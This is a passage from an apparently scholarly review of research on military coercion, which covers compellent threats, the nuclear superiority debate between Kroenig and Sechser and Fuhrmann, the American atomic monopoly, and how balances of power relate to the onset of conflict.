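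Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested the argument statistically on more than 200 threats. Targets gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect further challenges. According to Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, he found more resistance to challengers that were close by, had been aggressive toward the target before, or could project power well. The last result is surprising, because a threat should be more frightening when the challenger's army can reach the target. Sechser acknowledged that such data can't prove that targets resisted because they feared future demands.

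### Threats that cost too little

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) asks why weak states defy the United States even though it has historically carried out its ultimatums. She answers that a threat shows a state's determination only if a less determined state would not have made it. By the end of the Cold War, the United States had begun to reduce the burden of using force through a volunteer army, contractors, precision air power, drones, contributions from allies and borrowed money. Threatening a few weeks of bombing then requires so little sacrifice that the threat doesn't show how much the United States cares about the issue. The target may expect it to bomb briefly and then leave.

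The statistical evidence that American threats succeeded less often after the Cold War is thin. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that it comes from 19 threats. Six of the 11 made during the Cold War succeeded (55 percent), compared with two of the eight made afterward (25 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. At the same success rates, reaching the usual standard of statistical significance would take about 44 cases.

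He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes. In 1953 John Foster Dulles supposedly used a secret nuclear ultimatum to compel China to accept an armistice in Korea, but there is no evidence that the ultimatum reached Chinese officials. In 1970 the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean during Syria's invasion of Jordan, but they were there to deter the Soviet Union, and breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the Syrian tanks. In 1972 American bombers struck Hanoi and Haiphong, after which North Vietnam signed an agreement almost identical to one it had accepted three months earlier. Without these cases the Cold War success rate is 27 percent, and the decline that Chamberlain set out to explain almost disappears.

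He also objects to the logic. If force were cheap for the United States, a target would have no reason to doubt that America would use it, or keep using it. Sechser concludes that force is "not cheap enough" for the United States. Bombing is cheap, but the long ground war that could impose American terms on a stubborn government is still very expensive. Before the 2011 war in Libya, Barack Obama publicly ruled out ground troops, so Muammar Gaddafi had little need to guess at American resolve.

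Sechser's argument is stronger on this point. In the bargaining model, a state is more willing to fight when its cost of war is lower, and a target that can see the lower cost should take the threat more seriously. Sechser cites Amy Zegart's work on drones, which argues that this holds for campaigns a state can sustain for a long time at low cost. A less costly way of fighting would then add leverage to the extent that it lowers the threatening state's cost of fighting the war the target fears most, and not just the cost of the opening strikes.

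### What weak targets refuse to give up

Allen and Fordham (2011), in *From Melos to Baghdad*, compare reasons a state might refuse a much stronger one. The target may doubt the threat. It may expect guerrilla resistance to inflict losses on an occupier that outweigh the value of the occupier's objectives. It may value its territory and sovereignty so highly that no realistic military balance would persuade it to give them up. Or its political institutions may be unable to make the change the stronger state wants. The results support the explanations based on doubt about the threat and on the value of territory and sovereignty.

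They used the militarized dispute data and the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset, which covers crises in which a government saw a threat to its basic values. Neither dataset was built to record demands. Only 117 of the 435 ICB crises between 1918 and 2001 correspond to a threat in Sechser's data, so some apparent resistance in these sources may come from clashes in which no state made a demand.

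Still, the finding about territory seems plausible, since 123 of Sechser's 210 episodes involved a territorial demand. It could explain why threats fail so often. But it could explain why strong challengers fail more often than weak ones only if strong states also more often demand what their targets value most. Phil Haun, whom Sechser cites, argues that the United States does this by demanding regime change or valuable parts of the target's homeland.

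A threat can also make the target more determined. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, call this provocation and attribute it to concern for reputation and honor. Concessions to a bully may be more humiliating than the same concessions made quietly. They note, however, that other factors can make a target appear provoked.

### Promises to stop

A threat of force comes with a promise that the challenger will hold back if the target complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes the threat more credible but the promise less so. A state that would easily win a war can carry out its threat, but it can also make new demands after the target complies. Saddam Hussein had little reason to cooperate in 2002 if he expected the United States to overthrow him anyway. Gaddafi gave up his nuclear program in 2003 after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that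 Washington would not press for regime change. American aircraft helped bring him down eight years later, and other governments almost certainly noticed.

This explanation is simpler than Sechser's, in which the target fights so that the challenger will ask for less next time. Here the target fights because the challenger will ask for more whatever the target does, so conceding gains it nothing. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart in historical data, since both predict resistance when a target expects more demands.

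An online survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 tested the effects of power and past restraint. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu. China threatened to harass American forces in the region if the United States refused. Half of the stories, assigned at random, gave China the military advantage in the region, and the other half gave it to the United States. The stories also randomly varied whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands or had later pressed for more.

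Respondents then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat, how likely it was to cause trouble even if the United States conceded, and how firmly the United States should resist. The table gives the average change in each rating. Higher numbers mean more belief in the threat, more trust that China would not cause trouble after a concession, and more support for resistance.

| Rating | When China is the stronger side | When China kept its earlier agreement |
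| --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility of the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | about 0 |
| Credibility of the promise (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Resolve to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Greater power made China's promise less believable, as the theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat by about twice as much, so on balance a stronger China met less resistance. A record of restraint lowered resistance by about 13 percent without weakening the threat, so restraint helped China at least as much as military superiority did.

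These are modest effects on the opinions of ordinary citizens, who risked nothing and were giving away islands that another country administers. Cebul and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis on respondents who more closely resembled policymakers. The typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to act on its threat, so greater power could still make the threat more credible. Cebul and colleagues warn that the net effect could reverse if a target is already sure that the challenger will attack, because extra strength then can't add much to the threat's credibility but can still undermine the promise.

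The experiment and Sechser's historical record give opposite results on the effect of power, most likely because the experiment held the demand fixed. China asked for the same islands whether it was strong or weak. In real crises the challenger chooses what to ask for, and both Sechser's model and Haun's argument give reasons to expect a stronger challenger to ask for more. A challenger's strength may well make the target more willing to concede any given thing while also leading the challenger to demand things the target won't concede.

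### When force gets the credit

Older studies often found threats more effective, partly because of how they counted success. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, 2012) showed that the usual dispute and crisis datasets count territory that a state seized by force as if the state had won it by threat. These datasets record who came out ahead at the end. By that standard the Soviet Union prevailed over Finland, since it ended up with even more land than it had demanded. But its threat had failed, and over a hundred thousand Soviets died in the war that won the land.

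They were disputing the claim that democracies make more believable threats. In Sechser's data, democratic challengers succeeded 40 percent of the time and other challengers 42 percent. But the coding error matters even more for studies of power, because strong states are better at taking what a target has refused to hand over.

If strong states made 100 threats and weak states made 100, with success rates close to those in Sechser's table, targets would give in to 36 of the strong states' threats and 60 of the weak states'. Suppose the strong states then took what they wanted by force in half of the 64 cases where the target refused, and the weak states did so in a tenth of their 40. Counted by final outcome, the strong states would succeed 68 times and the weak states 64 times. Power would then seem to help a little, even though the threats themselves worked far better for the weak states.

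Counting wars that began without a threat can also make threats look less effective than they are. Walter Petersen, in his 1986 collection of compellent threats, treated every war between states as a failed threat. But Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in 1973 without demanding anything first, so they had made no threat that could fail.

### What the compliance rates leave out

Sechser's figures are good evidence that a stronger state cannot expect most of its explicit threats to work. They are much weaker evidence that strength itself makes a threat fail. The comparison uses no control variables and, like a hit rate, uses only which side ranks higher, here by military budget, and not how much larger that budget was.

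National budgets are also a poor measure of the forces near whatever is in dispute, so a state could be stronger overall and still make its threat from the weaker local position. In 1922 Turkey demanded that British, French and Italian troops leave territory it claimed. Britain alone spent far more on its armed forces than Turkey did, but Turkey had just beaten the Greek army and had troops in the area. That October the Allies agreed to let Turkey have eastern Thrace. Across the dataset, challengers that mobilized troops or staged maneuvers after making a threat got full compliance in 81 of 162 episodes, compared with 6 of 48 for those that did neither. The usual interpretation is that mobilizing shows resolve because it is costly, but it also moves forces to where they would fight.

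The dataset records the subject of each demand but not its size, so a low success rate does not rule out considerable leverage. If strong challengers demand twice as much as weak ones and succeed 36 percent of the time, while weak ones succeed 60 percent of the time, the strong still gain more per threat on average (0.72 against 0.60, where 1 is the size of a weak challenger's demand). Strong challengers can also take by force some of what the target refuses.

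The hardest problem is that the record omits demands that states never made. A minor power that wants something from a major one usually demands it only when it cares a great deal or has reason to think that the major power doesn't. The 47 challengers with smaller budgets had presumably chosen carefully when to make their demands. A strong state can be less selective, so its record includes more demands that were unlikely to succeed.

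Other concessions never enter the data because the stronger state didn't have to threaten. A target that expects to lose a confrontation may give way after a hint or before any demand, and it has the most reason to do so when the other side is much stronger. If there were enough of these concessions, counting them would reverse the ranking in Sechser's table. Finland refused Stalin's demands in 1939, and the Soviet Union invaded. In 1947 Finland turned down Marshall Plan aid to avoid antagonizing Moscow, so the Soviet Union got what it wanted without having to threaten another invasion.

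## Nuclear superiority and crisis outcomes

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a large lead in one military technology. CINC leaves them out and Souva's MMP treats them as one component among several, so political scientists have studied their effects separately. They usually call a state superior if it has more warheads than its opponent. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons help a state get what it wants, one of which found a large advantage while the other found none.

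### Crises between nuclear powers

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) starts from the theory of brinkmanship. When both sides can retaliate, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose. But each can raise the risk of an accidental one, for instance by putting bombers on alert or stopping the other side's ships. The crisis then becomes a contest over who will bear more risk.

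A simplified version of the theory shows how having more warheads could improve a state's odds in a crisis, and how a difference in stakes could cancel that advantage. Suppose a state gains V by winning the crisis, gains nothing by conceding, and loses C in a nuclear war. If r is the risk of war, the state will hold out as long as (1 − r)V is greater than rC, or equivalently, r is below V / (V + C). With V at 1 and C at 19, it tolerates a risk of up to 5 percent. An opponent with more warheads might hope to destroy some of the first state's weapons before they are launched. If that lowers the opponent's C to 9, it tolerates a risk of up to 10 percent and can outlast the first state. But if the first state values the issue three times as highly, its limit rises to 3/22, or about 14 percent, and the opponent backs down.

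Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from the ICB dataset, from the Korean War to the India–Pakistan standoff of 2001. Some crises involved more than two nuclear powers, so the 20 crises yield 26 pairs of states. Each pair appears twice, once from each side, which makes 52 observations. Kroenig counts a state as winning if it achieved its basic goals, and counts compromise, stalemate and defeat as failure.

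Kroenig's *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) reports that the superior side won a little over half the time and the inferior side 15 percent of the time. This works out to 14 and 4 wins in 26 pairs, so the superior side's odds of winning were about six times the inferior side's. The association between superiority and winning also held in regressions that controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and whether a state had a second-strike capability, meaning enough protected weapons to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

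### Threats by nuclear powers

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons make compellent threats more effective, most fully in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They used Sechser's dataset of compellent threats but defined success more strictly, counting a threat as successful only if the target met every demand without the challenger using force.

| Threats made by | Success rate | Success rate of all other threats |
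| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear-armed challengers | 20% | 32% |
| Nuclear-armed challengers against targets without nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% |

Their main regression controls for the conventional balance, the two states' history of conflict, what the demand was about, and whether the challenger mobilized or made a show of force. It estimates a 29 percent chance of success for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one, but the difference is not statistically significant. Without these controls, nuclear challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and non-nuclear challengers 32 percent. The 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about 25 points worse for nuclear challengers to 1 point better. Nuclear weapons are therefore unlikely to have given challengers a large advantage in this set of threats, unless the nuclear powers were making harder demands.

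Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for that. About half of the nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or a country's leadership, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands. Some demands failed even though the target could easily have met them. The United States threatened North Korea over the captured ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and Iran over the embassy hostages in 1979, and neither released its prisoners in response. These are reasonable checks, but a demand about policy isn't always a small one, as with the demand that Serbia stop its campaign in Kosovo.

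Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to compellence. They can destroy a city but can't be used to seize one intact, find a fugitive or free a hostage. A state that used them to win a limited dispute would also face sanctions, hostile alliances and further proliferation, and the harm would far outweigh the value of the prize. Targets know about both these limits and these consequences. Nuclear challengers also don't seem to have behaved more boldly than nonnuclear challengers. They mobilized or made a show of force in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for nonnuclear challengers.

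### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Kroenig studied only pairs in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Of the 51 threats by nuclear powers that *Standoffs* lists, only seven were against another nuclear power. The challenger clearly had more warheads in six of those seven, and it succeeded in three: the Soviet demand that Britain leave Suez in 1956, and the American demands that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and stop building a submarine base there in 1970. Three out of six is close to Kroenig's rate for superior states, but no clearly inferior nuclear power made a threat, so there is no rate for inferior states to compare it with. The Suez success is also doubtful, since American pressure on the pound probably did more than Soviet missiles to make Britain leave.

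The other 44 threats targeted states without nuclear weapons, and seven succeeded. If superiority in warheads gave general leverage, its effect should have been clearest in these cases.

The two studies also define winning differently. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels, and Moscow denounced the operation. Kroenig's data count this as an American victory over the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, object that the United States demanded nothing of the Soviets and the Soviets conceded nothing. Kroenig replies that deterrence and compellence are hard to separate even in the Cuban missile crisis, where the distinction depends on whether the status quo is dated before or after the missiles arrived. He therefore prefers to study every serious confrontation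 between nuclear powers. That is a good reason to include Cuba but not the Congo, where neither superpower was trying to deter or compel the other.

Researchers also disagree about how to count cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare the 52 observations to an exit poll that lists each voter twice. Kroenig answers that researchers normally study each participant because a crisis can have two winners or none. He adds that the pattern survives when each crisis is counted once: a superior state achieved its goals in 11 of the 20 crises (55 percent) and an inferior state in 4 (20 percent). Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the split of 14 wins to 4 among pairs of states. Superior states still succeed more often, but the evidence is much weaker than 52 independent observations would provide.

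Sechser and Fuhrmann's list also repeats events. The 1994 ultimatum to the Bosnian Serbs to withdraw their artillery from Sarajevo appears as three successes, one each for France, Britain and the United States. Merging joint threats reduces the ten successes to seven and the 41 failures to about 34, for a success rate of 17 percent, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the repetition.

Kroenig's result also depends on how he codes allies. He codes the Soviet Union as the winner of the 1961 Berlin crisis over the United States, Britain and France. It had fewer warheads than the United States but more than Britain or France, so he counts one win for the inferior side and two for the superior side. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that Britain and France relied on the American arsenal, which would make all three pairs defeats for the superior side. Recoding the British and French pairs changes the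 tally from 14 wins for the superior side and 4 for the inferior side to 12 and 6. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The Soviet victory is itself debatable, because Khrushchev had demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin, and they stayed.

Kroenig replies that allies don't always act together. The United States opposed Britain and France at Suez, so it makes no sense to count American warheads as Britain's in that crisis. He prefers to exclude states that have a nuclear patron, and reports that his main results hold when he does. He is right about Suez, but Berlin in 1961 was the opposite case, because American troops were in the city and the American guarantee was the whole basis of the Western position.

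Kroenig also attacked the threats dataset. In his opening critique (2013), he notes that in some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's supplementary models, states with fewer conventional forces and no nuclear weapons make more successful threats. He finds this so implausible that he blames the coding. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, and that scholars have long known that powerful states are often bad at coercion. Their answer is better here, because the stronger states may have demanded more.

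### Counting warheads

As with other capabilities, a ranking of nuclear arsenals ignores the size of the lead, and a ratio ignores scale, so 2 warheads against 1 gives the same ratio as 20,000 against 10,000. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried five measures, including possession, the number of warheads, the ratio and the difference, but none predicted success.

Warhead totals do not measure how many warheads a state could deliver. In 1962 the United States had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, a ratio of about eight to one, but only a few dozen Soviet missiles could reach the United States from Soviet soil. The American lead in deliverable warheads was therefore much greater than eight to one. Yet a few dozen missiles were enough to threaten the largest American cities, which is a reason to think the size of the lead mattered less.

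Even the ranking of India's and Pakistan's arsenals is uncertain. Kroenig codes India as superior in their crises, which make up four of the 20 he studies. But Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) point out in *Survivability not Superiority* that estimates of the two arsenals overlapped, and that American officials came to believe around 2000 that Pakistan had turned more of its nuclear material into weapons.

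They also re-ran Kroenig's main regression. His standard errors were supposed to treat the two observations of each pair as one event, but a corrupted variable sorted the data into 17 groups instead of 26. Fixing it raised the p-value on superiority from 0.003 to 0.039. A better correction for the small number of groups raised it to 0.072, above Kroenig's threshold for significance. Neither change altered any judgment about history. Kroenig had reported that the result held without Britain and France, but with the corrected standard errors, dropping them made it statistically insignificant.

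Next they listed codings they thought doubtful. France had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961, and most historians regard the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969 as a stalemate, but Kroenig codes them as a Soviet victory. To see how much these judgments mattered, they generated hundreds of versions of the data in which each disputed entry had a set probability of switching to their alternative coding. A probability of about 5 percent was enough to make the effect of superiority statistically insignificant, even at the looser 10 percent level. When they left the entries for India and Pakistan unchanged, the probability had to reach about 20 percent.

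For anyone interested in technology, the most damaging finding by Higgins and colleagues is that the side with more warheads also had greater conventional capabilities, except in the crises over Angola and Afghanistan. Kroenig's data therefore can't separate the effect of a nuclear lead from that of being stronger in general. Having a second-strike capability was more consistently associated with winning than superiority was, which would mean that being able to retaliate matters more than having the larger arsenal. Higgins and colleagues warn against relying on this result too, because it comes from the same 26 pairs.

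### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

Neither study covers the four years when the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none, the most lopsided nuclear balance there has been between great powers. Kroenig's crises are all between nuclear states, and the earliest American threat after Hiroshima in *Standoffs* dates from 1961. During its monopoly, the United States wanted a lot from the Soviet Union but never said it would use the bomb to get it.

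| Issue | What the United States wanted | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eastern Europe, 1945–48 | Free elections in Poland, broader governments in Romania and Bulgaria | Minor changes at first, then full communist control |
| Iran, 1946 | Soviet troops out by the wartime deadline | They left two months late, after Iran promised an oil concession that its parliament later rejected |
| Atomic energy, 1946–48 | Soviet acceptance of international control and inspection | Refused; the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 |
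| Berlin, 1948–49 | An end to the blockade of the western sectors | Lifted after an eleven-month airlift |

Secretary of State James Byrnes went to the London conference in September 1945 expecting the atomic bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had one in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. The Soviet withdrawal from Iran is the best candidate for a success of American nuclear pressure. Harry Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no trace of one, and a promise of Iranian oil gave Stalin a reason of his own to leave. During the Berlin blockade, the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and the blockade lasted another ten months.

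The monopoly was also less formidable than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and perhaps 50 in mid-1948, and specialist teams needed days to assemble each one. In 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The Soviet Union could thus respond to an atomic attack by invading countries the United States badly wanted to keep out of Soviet control.

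In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argued that the American nuclear monopoly probably made Stalin more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look like weakness. On this account, the bomb may have helped the United States keep what it had. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for bases in the Turkish Straits in 1946 and never attacked the aircraft supplying Berlin, though it might have acted the same way if the United States had not had the bomb.

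An open atomic ultimatum might have obtained more. Bertrand Russell and others wanted the West to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control while the monopoly lasted, even at the risk of war. Truman's government never tried this, so it is unknown whether it would have worked. Having the weapon without threatening to use it brought few concessions on the issues Moscow cared about most.

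### Later work

Research on the question predates the 2013 debate. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) cites research by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett on crises from 1900 to 1980, which concluded that seeking nuclear superiority was unlikely to be the best way for the United States to protect itself or its allies. Carnegie considers the evidence since then mixed. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) also finds the evidence mixed, with conflicting statistical results but case studies that mostly find no significant advantage.

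*The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (2023), by Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin, offers a way to reconcile some of these results. In their data, superior states win more often when the two arsenals are similar in size but have no advantage when the arsenals are very unequal. They reason that a state facing annihilation will give way before a crisis starts, unless giving way also threatens its existence. In the brinkmanship formula, a very inferior state with C at 99 and an ordinary stake of 1 tolerates only a 1 percent risk, so it concedes early and never enters the data. If its survival is at issue, its stake might be 15, which raises the limit to about 13 percent. The unequal crises that do occur are therefore mostly with states fighting for survival, which are very hard to frighten. The Soviet Union was very inferior in 1945–1949, though, and its conduct doesn't look much like early concession.

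*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes the conflicting findings to differences among the crises. Some may depend on deliberate decisions to strike first and others on the risk of losing control. If so, superiority may matter in some crises and not in others, and its average effect will depend on which crises a study includes. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives superiority a narrow role of this kind. It helps the target of coercion resist demands when the target is weak in conventional forces but far ahead in nuclear ones. Such a state threatens to escalate as a last resort, and its opponent believes the threat because it is aware of its own nuclear inferiority.

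Two publications from 2026 address the question without a new statistical test. *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026) builds a game-theoretic model in which the nuclear balance can affect the outcome of a war, and identifies conditions under which greater nuclear capabilities improve a state's security. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* argues that the leaders who managed nuclear crises found superiority irrelevant or a source of dangerous pressure. It also objects to treating these crises as interchangeable data points, arguing that personalities, miscalculation and luck decided them. This objection is serious with only 20 cases, and it limits how confidently anyone can say that superiority has *no* effect.

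If nuclear superiority discouraged opponents, they should also start fewer crises with the superior state. Kyungwon Suh tested this in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (2023) and found little sign that a more favorable nuclear balance protects a state from crises that its opponent initiates. The result held across several measures of the balance. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons encourage their owners to make demands and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to issue compellent threats.

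## Power balances and who starts conflicts

Two schools disagree about which balance of power keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theorists argue that parity, or rough equality, deters both states. In their view, a state with a marked advantage, known as preponderance, can make large demands and will sometimes fight to enforce them. Preponderance theorists argue that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that a much weaker one would be foolish to fight. They expect war near parity, where both sides can believe they would win. In his power transition theory, A. F. K. Organski adds that the danger is greatest when a rising, dissatisfied state catches up with a dominant one.

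By the mid-1990s, researchers disagreed about whether war is less likely when power is evenly balanced. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) lists two researchers who found parity more peaceful and two who found preponderance more peaceful. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey, who created CINC, had found that parity was associated with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Others found no significant relationship, and Edward Mansfield found war least likely when power was distributed either very evenly or very unevenly. Some of these scholars studied pairs of states and others studied how power was spread among all the great powers, so they were partly answering different questions.

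The usual benchmark for pairs is Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, which covers the onset of war between all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Bremer started with seven conditions that scholars had linked to war, including rough equality of power. Taken one at a time, they generally did go with more wars. When he estimated their effects together, six conditions marked a war-prone pair, in order of declining importance:

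1. The two states are neighbors.
2. They are not allies.
3. They lack advanced economies.
4. They are not democracies.
5. Neither is overwhelmingly stronger than the other.
6. At least one is a major power.

The result for power favors the preponderance school, but power ranks only fifth, and the result concerns very large advantages. Even if a pair of states at ten to one is safer than a pair at two to one, exact equality may not be the most dangerous balance.

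### The gap between power and benefits

Powell argues that both schools leave out what each state already has. If one state becomes stronger, its opponent is more likely to accept any given demand, which makes war less likely. But the stronger state also demands more, which makes war more likely. The preponderance school emphasizes the first effect and the balance-of-power school the second. Powell built a bargaining model to work out the net effect.

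In the model, two states make offers and counteroffers over a territory until they agree or one attacks. Each knows both sides' chances of winning a war, but not the other's cost of fighting, which could be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory.

Suppose A holds half of the territory and would win a war for all of it with probability 0.8. If B offers nothing, A attacks whenever its cost of fighting is below 0.3, so the chance of war is 30 percent. Each extra hundredth of the territory that B offers lowers that chance by one percentage point. Whether this is worthwhile depends on B's own cost of fighting. If that cost is below 0.4, B does best by offering nothing and accepting the 30 percent risk. If it is higher, B makes concessions, and the risk falls steadily from 30 percent at a cost of 0.4 to zero at a cost of 1, for an average of 15 percent. The overall chance of war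 is therefore

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.21

More generally, let g be the size of the gap between A's chance of winning and its share of the territory. The chance of war is g − g² for gaps up to one half and stays at 25 percent for larger ones. The table applies this formula to A's chance of winning and its current share.

| A's chance of winning | Chance of war if A holds 50% | Chance of war if A holds 80% |
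| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 9% |

Parity is safe in the first column and dangerous in the second. A researcher who measures only relative power will combine pairs from both columns, and the result will depend on which kind is more common in the data. Powell suggests this as one reason the earlier studies disagreed.

The figure of 25 percent comes from the assumption about costs. Whatever the states believe about each other's costs, though, war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the balance of power, as long as the states don't enjoy taking risks. This result does depend on how the crisis unfolds. In a model of Fearon's, one state seizes something and the other must accept the loss or fight. The chance of war in that model doesn't vary with the balance of power, because the first state takes more when it is stronger.

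### Measuring who has what

Testing Powell's claim requires measuring each state's share of the benefits, and Powell admitted that he had no good way to do this. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman had estimated how much states valued the status quo. But Powell showed that, for risk-neutral states, their measure amounts to assuming that every pair divides the benefits equally, which removes the variation in shares needed to test his claim.

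*A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020) distinguishes military power, which determines who would win a war, from political power, which determines who gets what in peacetime. For 325 pairs of neighboring countries between 1960 and 2011, it uses a state's share of the pair's soldiers as a proxy for military power and its share of their combined GDP as a proxy for political power. The mismatch is the difference between the two shares, so a state with 70 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the GDP has a mismatch of 0.3.

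Conflicts began more often when the mismatch was larger. In the model without control variables, the chance of a conflict beginning in a given year is about 4.8 percent with no mismatch and 8.8 percent with a mismatch of 0.3. The association was about as strong with each of three sets of controls. Herrera and his co-authors present these figures as illustrative correlations and leave causation to later work.

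That caution is justified because a government that expects a conflict recruits soldiers, which raises its military share and creates a mismatch before the fighting starts. The proxies may also be wrong about which side is stronger. North Korea has more soldiers than South Korea and a tiny fraction of its GDP, so by this measure its share of power far exceeds its share of benefits. A measure of power that accounts for wealth, such as Beckley's net resources, would rank South Korea well ahead. The states with a large mismatch may therefore be poor, heavily armed ones, which could be prone to conflict for other reasons.

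In 2008, William Reed, David Clark, Timothy Nordstrom and Wonjae Hwang tested Powell's argument on pairs of states, using the capability ratio for power and a separate measure of how benefits were divided. They concluded that conflict was not always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with DOE scores, their machine-learned forecasts of who would prevail in a dispute, and found that conflict was always most likely under that condition.

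The new result is what Powell's model predicts, since the gap between power and benefits is widest when a strong state has few benefits. It also shows how much a poor measure of power can matter, because errors in the capability ratio blur that gap and could easily have hidden the pattern in the original analysis. However, the re-analysis changed the measure of power but kept the measure of benefits, which is probably the less reliable of the two. It also shows which pairs of states face the greatest danger of conflict, but not how much greater their danger is than that of other pairs.

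### Who makes threats

A state with more power than benefits can threaten instead of attacking. Souva modeled which states issue compellent threats and found that a state with a larger share of the pair's major weapons, measured by MMP, was more likely to make one. He then tried different measures of relative power in the model and compared how well each version fitted the data, using AIC scores (lower is better).

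| Measure of relative power | AIC |
| --- | --- |
| Military spending | 2491 |
| MMP | 2492 |
| DOE scores | 2502 |
| Net resources | 2530 |

The one-point difference between military spending and MMP is negligible. The 38-point gap between MMP and net resources is very unlikely to arise by chance, so it is strong evidence that MMP, the weapons measure, fits better. But that gap is only about 1.5 percent of the total score, and switching from the worst measure to the best would barely change the forecast for a typical pair.

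Net resources predicted the winners of wars reasonably well but came last here, possibly because the formula gives high scores to small rich countries, which have little reason to threaten anyone and few means of doing so. These countries also rarely fight wars, so the problem seldom shows up in a list of wars. Spending and weapons may also predict threats partly because governments arm before making them.

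Stronger states thus threaten more often, which may help explain why the threats of bigger spenders succeeded less often in Sechser's data.

### One dataset, two answers

*The Balance of Power and War* shows how easily a researcher can reach opposite conclusions about power and conflict. It runs two regressions on the same dataset of confrontations between states from 1816 to 2014, changing only one thing between them. Both control for whether the states are neighbors, whether either is a major power, how far apart their capitals are, and how long they have been at peace.

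The first regression uses directed dyads, so each pair of states appears twice a year, once with each state as the potential initiator. Its coefficient on the logged power ratio is 0.084, so a tenfold power advantage raises the odds of starting a confrontation by 21 percent (0.0843 × ln 10 = 0.194, and e^0.194 = 1.21). The textbook presents this as support for balance-of-power theory, which predicts that stronger states will be more aggressive.

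The second regression uses undirected dyads, so each pair of states appears once a year. The outcome is whether any confrontation began, and the power variable is the logged ratio of the stronger state's power to the weaker's. In this regression, a greater imbalance is associated with less conflict, as power transition theory predicts. The textbook does not explain why the two results differ, but uses the contradiction to warn how much findings can depend on small choices in research design.

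Both results can be true because the first regression is about which state starts a confrontation and the second is about whether either does. The directed coefficient implies that in a pair with a ten-to-one imbalance, the stronger state is 1.47 times as likely as the weaker one to start a confrontation. The invented figures below use that ratio.

| | A starts | B starts | Either starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
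| A and B equally strong | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| A ten times as strong | 0.96% | 0.65% | 1.61% |

In the lopsided pair, the stronger state, A, is more likely than B to start a conflict, but conflict is less likely overall than in an evenly matched pair. B is much more cautious than it would be against an equal, and A is slightly less active, perhaps because B gives way earlier.

The directed regression could not have shown this drop. Its formula has one coefficient for the power ratio, so an advantage must lower the weaker side's log-odds by as much as it raises the stronger side's. For the pair above, this would raise A's chance from 1.00 to about 1.21 percent and lower B's to 0.82. The total would rise slightly, to 2.04 percent, whatever the data looked like. A single regression could show both patterns if it included the ratio and the size of the imbalance as separate variables.

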